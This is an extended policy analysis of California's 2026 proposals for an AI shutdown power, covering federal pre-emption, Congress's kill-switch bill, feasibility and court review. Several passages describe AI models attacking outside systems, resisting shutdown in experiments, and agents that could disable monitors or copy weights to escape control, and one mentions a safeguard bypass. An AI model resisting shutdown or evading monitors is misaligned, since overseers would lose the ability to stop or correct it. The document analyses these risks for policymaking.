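Trump had set out the economic case against state AI laws nine months earlier, in an executive order of 11 December 2025. The White House's *ENSURING A NATIONAL POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025) argues that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

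The complaint about startups is weak against Newsom's four proposals, which cover only large frontier developers. The complaint about bias doesn't apply to them, because a kill switch doesn't change what a model tells its users. The complaint about borders is serious, because a developer may serve customers everywhere from the same servers. A shutdown ordered by California could then cut off users in Texas or Germany who can't vote there.

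California could reply that the harm from a dangerous model can also cross borders. The case for a single national rule is also weaker because Congress had not passed one as of September 2026.

### Whether the federal order could reach California's plans

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The day after Trump signed his order, Representative Ted Lieu's office said that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws". Lieu, a California Democrat, had said that month that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

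The December order gives federal officials other ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
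- States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Agencies were also to consider making other grants depend on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would pre-empt state laws in conflict with Trump's policy.

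Newsom's order gives the task force almost nothing to challenge, since it only sets deadlines for state officials and asks them for advice. The task force would have more to challenge if the Legislature enacted the four proposals. The December order singles out state laws that may violate the First Amendment's free speech protections by compelling AI developers to disclose information. Federal lawyers could try that argument against wider incident reporting or the publication of verifiers' findings. It would be harder to use against a kill switch, because keeping the ability to turn off a machine isn't speech.

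They would more likely challenge a kill switch law as a burden on interstate commerce, though they would be far from certain to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. A law that let California switch off a service for the whole country would go further than the pork law, which only set conditions for sales within the state.

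The December order also exempts a few subjects from the bill that advisers were to draft, including child safety and the state's own purchases of AI, but not catastrophic risk. California might therefore be in a stronger position if it required a kill switch in AI sold to state agencies, though the exemptions apply only to the draft bill, not to the task force.

Newsom's office took the threat seriously. *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, from the Governor of California, lists the state laws the office thought were at risk, including those on frontier models and catastrophic harm. We found no federal lawsuit against those laws, so the courts may not have had a chance to rule on the dispute.

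### Pre-emption and a kill switch in Congress

Congress, unlike Trump, has the power to override state laws, and the bipartisan proposals there became less restrictive of those laws during 2026. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban would probably have covered all four of Newsom's proposals.

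Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. As introduced, it would keep states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. That would still block the embedded verifiers, the checks on safety documents and the wider incident reporting. The kill switch, which attracted the most attention in California, is not obviously in any of those categories, so it might have been the only proposal to survive.

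On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only less protective state laws. Under that version, California could have gone ahead with all four proposals as long as its rules were stricter than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast noted at the end of the month that no bill text had been published.

Congressman Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that defied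 the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, attacked the bill with a headline warning of government shutting down AI "on a whim". The duty to consult other officials makes an arbitrary shutdown less likely, but the bill's trigger is broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported for Reuters that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. Models often do things their developers did not intend, so how widely the bill applies depends heavily on how officials interpret "risky".

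In other respects, the bill is narrow. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, are offered to other people, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model might therefore escape the rules for its first year on sale, when people know least about it. Incidents are also reportable only if they happen outside structured testing. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

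Moran's support shows that the kill switch had Republican backing too. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but he wanted people to keep the ability to control it. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He also said he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further than the federal standard. From January he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls, which gives California a useful ally against federal pre-emption.

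Geoffrey Hinton briefed lawmakers on Capitol Hill two days before Newsom signed the order. Asked how long governments had to put safeguards in place, he said "maybe a year, but not much more than a year", as quoted in China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026).

### The White House position by November

The Trump administration had softened its position considerably by the time Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The White House had also issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei credited with calling for steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

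In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

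Two months earlier, Trump had written that AI needed no guardrail except himself. The talks also weakened his argument that only China would welcome limits on AI, since he was now discussing them with China. But Trump could accept guardrails negotiated with China's president and still support a ban on state laws and send the task force to court against California.

### Newsom's presidential prospects

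Newsom is widely expected to run for president in 2028, so it is natural to suspect he issued the order with that in mind. Kuang called him a likely contender but did not accuse him of this. Charles came closer to doing so with a headline about Newsom "bashing Trump."

There is some evidence that the order was politically motivated. Newsom attacked the federal government in both of his announcements. On 18 September he condemned its "abject failure" to oversee AI, and five days later he accused Trump of "ignoring his responsibility to protect Americans", according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The order came 46 days before the midterm elections, when AI was becoming a political liability for the president's party. It also let Newsom look decisive without imposing anything on an industry that is important to California's economy and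 tax revenue.

But Newsom had been working on AI safety well before the summer's incidents made the subject popular. He commissioned an expert report in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. He had also been attacking Trump over AI since at least December 2025, when he accused him and Sacks of "running a con". The recommendations were due 13 days after the midterms, too late to help any candidate. The attack on Hugging Face and the industry's own warnings would have given any governor of California a reason to act that month.

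Newsom might have signed the order in September 2026 because he wanted to be president or because he was worried about AI, so its timing doesn't reveal his motive. A better test is how hard he worked to turn the recommendations into law, because pushing for legislation would mean a fight with companies whose support a presidential candidate might want.

### Three devices with the same name

Newsom did not define "kill switch", and the term can mean three things: a developer's ability to stop a model on its own servers, a state's power to order the developer to do so, or a way to stop copies that the developer does not control. Charles described the switch as something companies would create "in their programs", which sounds like a mechanism inside every copy.

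Suppose a developer has two equally capable models. It keeps one on its own servers and sells access to it. It has published the weights of the other, and thousands of people have downloaded them. Criminals use agents built on both models to attack companies.

| Kind of kill switch | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops its own servers | Stops the agents, and cuts off every other user | Stops only the developer's copy, and the attack continues |
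| A state orders the developer to stop | Has the same effect, even if the developer would rather keep selling | The developer can take down the files but cannot recall them |
| Someone reaches copies elsewhere | Matters only if a copy has been stolen or has escaped | Might stop copies on rented machines, but not on machines the criminals own |

An agent using the hosted model needs a new response from the developer's servers for each step, so it can't plan or act once those responses stop. But ordinary malware it has already planted on other computers would keep running, and the victims would still have to remove it. If the developer could identify the criminals' accounts, it could also block only those and leave other customers unaffected.

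A developer cannot turn off a model that other people have downloaded. A state could order the people running it to stop, but it would first have to find them, and many could be in other countries. Police can seize machines and cloud companies can cut off customers, but these measures, while useful, are slow and work on one operator at a time.

A developer could instead design the software to require regular authorisation to run, but anyone who has the weights can load them into different software without that check. A remote switch in every copy would also carry the hacking risk that Andreessen Horowitz raised in 2024. In theory, chips could block a model from running without regular authorisation, but that would require new hardware and would not affect chips already in use.

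If thieves steal a hosted model's weights, or an agent copies them to a machine outside the company, shutting down the developer's servers will not stop that copy, just as it would not stop a downloaded model. Protecting the weights therefore matters as much as having a kill switch.

### Evidence on feasibility

The best evidence that a government can take a hosted model offline comes from June 2026, three months before the order, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

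The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Roll Call reported that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model when a government acts and restore it later. The episode also supports the worry about borders, because a restriction aimed at some users affected all of them. It does not show that a shutdown would have stopped an incident like July's, because Anthropic cut off its customers, whereas OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test without customers. A law that covered only public access would not apply to such tests. SB 1047 was better designed for this, since its full shutdown included training and every copy the developer controlled.

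Detection may be a harder problem than the switch. Hugging Face reported July's attack without knowing who was behind it. Stopping OpenAI's test would have been simple compared with tracing the attack to it. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the department, which is far too long if officials are to interrupt an attack by software that acts in seconds. The developer, or someone watching inside the company, would have to make the first decision.

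The experts quoted on the order before November offered little technical detail. Ajwang Rading of UCLA told the Daily Bruin that regulation gives the government a legal way to ensure companies make safe technology. Neither Rading nor Sanford Williams, the colleague who called a kill switch promising, explained how one would work or which copies of a model it would reach. Jason Goldman, one of Newsom's advisers, had already called reliable shutdown one of the hardest questions in the field. Moran called for "achievable policy" on control, but his bill leaves the detailed rules to a federal cybersecurity agency.

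Models might also interfere with a shutdown, as some have in laboratory experiments, although those experiments use artificial situations and researchers disagree about what the behaviour means. A switch is safer if it works without the model's cooperation, such as one that cuts power to the server. But developers increasingly use AI agents to run their own computer systems, and an agent with enough access could disable a monitor or move a copy of the model before anyone acted. The switch's operators would therefore need controls that no model could change.

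Doubts that a kill switch would work are a good reason for a verifier's ongoing checks, the part of Newsom's proposal that gets the least attention. A company could rehearse a shutdown on a few servers, time it and look for processes that kept running. Such drills would cost much less than turning off the whole service, and they would reveal some of the failures that can't be seen in a written plan. They could not show how a model would behave if it had a real chance to escape.

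### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

A hospital might use the hosted model to summarise patient records and check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If the developer shut the model down because of an attack elsewhere, the hospital would lose both services through no fault of its own. Staff could do the work by hand, but it would take longer, and some might be out of practice. The danger would be greater if the hospital had no backup or the shutdown came during an emergency.

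A second hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own machines would be unaffected. The switch works most reliably on the developer's paying customers, who are mostly harmless, and least reliably on criminals with private copies. Frequent false alarms could also lead cautious hospitals to move to downloaded models, which would put more AI use beyond the switch's reach.

Whether a shutdown is worthwhile also depends on the size of the threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day's shutdown costs users $50 million and would prevent an attack causing $10 billion in damage. On money alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 0.5%. Officials would rarely know that chance during an incident, and they would also have to weigh possible deaths from the shutdown against possible deaths from the attack. The penalties in Lieu's bill would also push a developer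 to comply before disputing an order, even if it had good reason to think the order was a mistake.

Supporters of a kill switch had several answers. Lieu's bill would let officials slow a system down instead of stopping it, and SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both Lieu's bill and SB 813, argued that the greater danger was having no way to stop a model. He told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies "can actually shut a system down" when it causes serious harm or escapes human control.

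His argument is a strong case for requiring developers to have a working switch, since an unused switch doesn't harm hospitals. Giving a state official the power to use it is a separate decision and needs more safeguards. A law could require hospitals and other essential services to keep a backup, let the developer restore a narrow version of the model for them, and give the developer a quick way to challenge a shutdown order in court. These safeguards would make a mistake easier to correct, though they wouldn't remove the risk of one.

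## The November 2026 recommendations and the responses to them

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report which recommends letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model. The Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. It also recommends compulsory safety standards, compulsory outside checks and a power to limit the use of AI to build more advanced AI. Like the September order, the report puts no duty on any company, which only a new law could do.

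Newsom presented the report in Washington. *Huge* (AJ, 2026), a post in a newsletter for fans of a Newsom presidential campaign, quotes him telling reporters, "This is an action document." He said he was already working with legislators on bills. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he also called on Congress and President Trump to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum.

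### Safety standards and who must meet them

Under the November recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, and outsiders would test a company's models during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The wording of the September order suggested that verifiers would decide which standards were good enough. Under the recommendations, they would instead check whether companies met the state's minimum. A verifier could still apply the standards leniently, but it could not attract clients by choosing easy ones.

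Khari Johnson of CalMatters listed the main proposals in an article that Lost Coast Outpost ran as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). He noted that the state's standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and would refer to national and international standards.

It is less clear which companies would have to follow them. The governor's summary refers to "all AI companies", which could include a startup with ten employees. The laws that the report builds on are narrower. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, a category limited to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company could therefore spend billions on research and avoid those duties because its revenue was still too low. The report would close this gap by also covering companies that invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue.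 AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, endorsed this change in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive responses.

### Choosing and paying the verifiers

California would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. Some verifiers would work inside the laboratories, as Newsom's order had proposed.

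A licensed verifier still wants to be hired again. Johnson reported that Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. This is unusually direct evidence because Saurous was describing his own line of work and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors so that companies would not choose their own. Some evidence that this could work comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan. Some factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The assigned auditors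 reported pollution much more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it does not show that assignment alone would be enough. Measuring a factory's pollution is also easier than checking whether a model might deceive its developer.

However, the report presents assignment only as an option. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, noted that the report explicitly leaves the Legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them, which he thought was an encouraging sign. Trade groups and developers can therefore still argue for keeping the choice of verifier.

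Companies would pay a surcharge on their audit fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. Johnson does not give a rate. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on audits (an invented figure), a 10% surcharge would raise $20 million a year, very little by the standards of AI computing. A surcharge would also slightly discourage voluntary audits, so it makes more sense if audits are compulsory.

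The report also recommends extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, some of whom know the most about a laboratory's problems.

### Reporting incidents within 48 hours

Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the usual 15 days under SB 53. They would also have to report a wider range of incidents.

The wider range of reportable incidents may matter more than the shorter deadline. California had decided that the July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI would not have had to report it under that law, whether the deadline was 48 hours or 15 days. Bullock thought the incident-reporting proposals looked very close to what he would have recommended, but cautioned that much depended on a bill's exact wording.

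Even a 48-hour deadline is too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it would let officials investigate sooner, warn other companies and check whether the danger had passed.

### A cap on AI that builds AI

Officials recommended that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom had not asked them to study such limits, but his order let them add proposals of their own. The officials also wanted developers to disclose how much computing power they were using to automate AI development.

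Bullock joked that he had not expected to find on page six that "we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT", and Newsroom America then misleadingly described the report as including a ban. The state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe, according to *Newsom*, published on AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign's website. The campaign quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

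AI Special Session calls on lawmakers to impose the cap now. It argues that AI moves faster than government, so it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. The report's approach does depend on officials recognising the danger in time. Figures on computing power would give them only a rough idea of it, because a company could use the same amount of computing to fix bugs or to design a much more capable model.

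That ambiguity also complicates an immediate cap. Developers already use AI for a lot of ordinary programming, and lawmakers would have to separate this from the research they wanted to limit. A strict limit in one state could also push the work elsewhere. AVERI responded by proposing that the verifiers' first priority be to monitor steps towards recursive self-improvement, which would give officials better grounds for deciding when to use the power.

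### How a shutdown order would work

The September order left open who could use a kill switch. The recommendations put one in the developer's hands and let the state order the developer to use it. The Governor of California and Johnson describe the following sequence:

1. Before any emergency, the developer prepares a protocol for containing risks and shutting its models down. An outside check confirms the protocol, and developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown.
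2. When a system goes wrong, the developer has the first chance to contain it.
3. If the developer refuses to act, state officials decide whether the system is dangerous enough to count as an emergency.
4. If it is, they order an immediate shutdown.

Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, described a further power to require corrective action. This power could let officials order a narrower remedy, such as fixing a test environment, before resorting to a full shutdown.

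The most contentious details are missing from these short descriptions:

| Question | What the descriptions establish | What they leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | State officials | Which official, and whether anyone else must agree |
| On what finding? | A dangerous system and an emergency | How likely and how serious the harm must be |
| Which systems? | Large AI systems, for the duty to demonstrate a shutdown | Whether an order could cover internal tests or copies that other people have downloaded |
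| How fast must the company comply? | Immediately | What counts as immediate, and whether essential users get time to switch |
| When does a court review the order? | Nothing | Whether review comes before or after the shutdown, and who has to prove what |

The full report probably answers some of these questions, since Bullock praised its "very useful" treatment of how emergency shutdown powers should work.

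Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) quotes Politico's account, in which officials could intervene if they determined that models were "at risk of going rogue". A risk is much easier to allege than an attack in progress. If the law required only a risk, officials could act before anyone was hurt, but they could also shut down a model that would never have caused harm.

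The state could act only after a company refused to, so its power is narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. In most emergencies a developer would want to stop its own model. The state's power would matter mainly when the developer disagreed about the danger, or agreed but did not want to lose the revenue. A developer that disagrees may be honest and even correct, so the timing of court review is very important.

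### Shutting down a model before a judge has ruled

The main civil liberties objection to such a power is that an official could shut down a lawful service without first convincing a judge. People use AI models to write, do research and ask questions about politics. An official who disliked a company or its model's answers could call the model dangerous and shut it down. Even if the company won quickly in court, the ruling might come after an election or after the company had lost major customers. Charles had raised a similar fear about Ted Lieu's federal bill in July.

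American courts are particularly suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled in a Maryland case that a censor who wants to block a film must promptly go to court and prove that the law allows it. It is uncertain how far this protects AI models. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. But even if a model's answers are not speech, its users have their own right to receive information and to express themselves.

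The objection also applies to ordinary business. The Constitution generally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before depriving it of property, and a shutdown could cost a developer and its customers many millions of dollars a day.

Supporters of the power can reply that emergencies cannot wait for a hearing, and the Supreme Court has accepted this argument in other industries. In 1908 it let Chicago inspectors seize and destroy spoiled food without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a federal law that let officials immediately halt surface mining that endangered the public. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to respond within five days.

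California has already used a similar power against an AI system. In October 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless car permits with immediate effect after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department did not need a judge's approval first. But spoiled food, mines and driverless cars raise no serious free speech issue, so these cases are a better answer to the objection about business than to the one about speech.

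The concern about free speech therefore depends largely on why officials want to stop a model. If its agents are breaking into other companies' computers, the state is trying to stop an attack, and any effect on speech is incidental. The order looks much more like censorship if officials object to what the model tells people. Instructions for making a biological weapon are a difficult case because the information itself is dangerous. A law could reduce the risk of abuse by limiting emergency orders to defined events, such as an attack on outside computers or a developer's loss of control over its model.

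A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing fully from the other side, so supporters also overstate their case if they assume that courts are always slow. A few more hours may make little difference if officials learn of an incident from a report that a company files two days later, but they matter far more when an attack is under way and each hour brings new victims. Some judges would also struggle to assess the technical evidence in that time, although the officials who issue the order might too.

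One solution would be to let an order take effect at once but expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The state would have to prove its case, and the developer could ask for an earlier hearing. This would not help a hospital that lost an important service in the first hour, but it would stop officials from using emergency power to keep a model offline for months.

Such limits matter more because Newsom hopes Washington will copy the plan. If it does, federal officials would hold the shutdown power, and they answer to a president whom Newsom accuses of recklessness about AI. Anyone drafting the law should assume that officials they distrust will eventually hold that power.

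In the week Newsom released the report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks carried out by its agents. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI had wanted a different court action, an injunction against new models. A lawsuit can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but this one was filed four months after the attack on Hugging Face, too late to interrupt it.

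### Anthropic's response

Anthropic responded through its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, one of the experts Newsom turned to after vetoing SB 1047. According to Johnson, the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation of AI models.

Anthropic's response was consistent with the framework it had published in June. Its praise for the conversation and for independent evaluation did not commit it to a particular bill or show that it would accept state shutdown orders. But Amodei had proposed in June that governments be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, so the company had no general objection to a government taking a product off the market.

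### Safety advocates and the advisers

The governor's office published its collection of responses the day after the release. It chose them to show support, so we cannot infer from them how the wider public or the industry reacted. OpenAI, the trade groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the White House may all have responded elsewhere.

Jay Shooster, executive director of Citizen Safe AI, wrote that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law. Jason Wolfe, whom the governor's office listed without an affiliation, said he "personally" supported many of the proposals and planned to advocate for them.

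Bullock's response is more informative because he changed his mind about one part of the plan, the kill switch proposal. He had expected it "to be kind of silly / not useful" and was pleasantly surprised. The report described a legal power and the procedures governing it, which he could judge on their merits.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, had moved further. The first version of that bill offered companies legal protection in return for voluntary certification, but Freedman now wanted state and federal governments to "mandate that [independent verification organizations] measure and address risk". He expected disputes over cost, timing and the division of power between the states and Washington, but thought that "the time for navel-gazing is over". His support is some evidence of how far the debate had moved, though Fathom had promoted such verifiers for years and was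 always likely to welcome a plan that made them compulsory.

In July, Woodside's Secure AI Project had supported SB 813 only if lawmakers amended it. He now praised embedded evaluators, minimum standards and emergency orders, and urged Newsom and the Legislature to act immediately. AVERI also wanted the Legislature to hold a special session or Newsom to use his existing powers.

Two of the advisers also spoke more sharply than they had in September. Alondra Nelson had praised the order then for asking the right questions, but she now accused big technology companies of "a willingness to roll the dice on our safety and security". Rob Reich complained in Newsroom America that there was more oversight of a frontier developer's cafeteria than of its models. The comparison fits the shutdown power, because California health inspectors can close a kitchen on the spot if they find an immediate danger,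 and the owner gets a hearing afterwards.

### The governor-elect's commitment

Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor, promised to build on the report. He said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that this would begin to change in January. He intended to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He had also supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

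In his statement in the Governor of California's collection, he made a fairly specific commitment on the shutdown power but did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, the proposal that some advocates cared about most. He called the report "a starting point" and promised to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which would let him make the rules stricter or weaker. By early December, he had not published a bill or a timetable.

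### The attempt to pass a law before January

A special session was Newsom's most realistic chance to sign the recommendations into law himself, because his term ends on 4 January 2027. The new Legislature convenes on 7 December. In a regular session, the state constitution bars legislators from acting on most bills until the 31st day after introduction, unless three quarters of the house agree to waive the wait. A bill introduced on the first day would normally have to wait until 7 January, three days after Newsom leaves office. A special session does not have this waiting period.

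On 23 November, Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that he would "love" to call a special session but needed "a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). A governor can summon legislators without their leaders' consent but cannot make them pass anything. By 26 November, legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session. AI Special Session was asking supporters to phone state officials and press for one.

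By 1 December Newsom was preparing for the work to continue without him. He said at a Politico event in San Francisco that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them. Wolffe identified two relevant proposals but did not establish whether they were among the four. In October, before the report came out, Senator Josh Becker had announced a bill on "pacing" AI development. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations. His bill would replace the voluntary approach of the law Newsom had signed less than three months earlier.

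Newsom still preferred a special session, which Wolffe reported would let the laws take effect immediately. That would require a two-thirds vote in each house. Otherwise, under the state constitution, a law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. That is still much sooner than for an ordinary bill passed in the summer of 2027, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. The same two-thirds vote could also speed up a bill in the regular session, so Becerra could get a law into force quickly without calling a special one.

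Wolffe thought Becerra was now more likely than Newsom to call a session. His spokesperson did not immediately respond when she asked for comment.

In the meantime, Newsom planned to issue another executive order in the week of 7 December, so that state agencies could "hit the ground running" if the bills passed in the next few months. He bristled when asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, and said he was doing his job. "There's no time to waste," he said, according to the full text of Wolffe's article, which Lost Coast Outpost ran as *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Becerra could withdraw the order once he took office, but he would have little reason to if he meant to pass the same laws.

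The Legislature had passed SB 813 almost unanimously in August, but that vote doesn't reliably predict support for the new bills, because audits under SB 813 were voluntary. Legislators who liked that approach may hesitate to let an official shut down one of California's largest companies. They also have to consider the federal FRONTIER Act, which could still block some of the new duties, depending on which version Congress passes.
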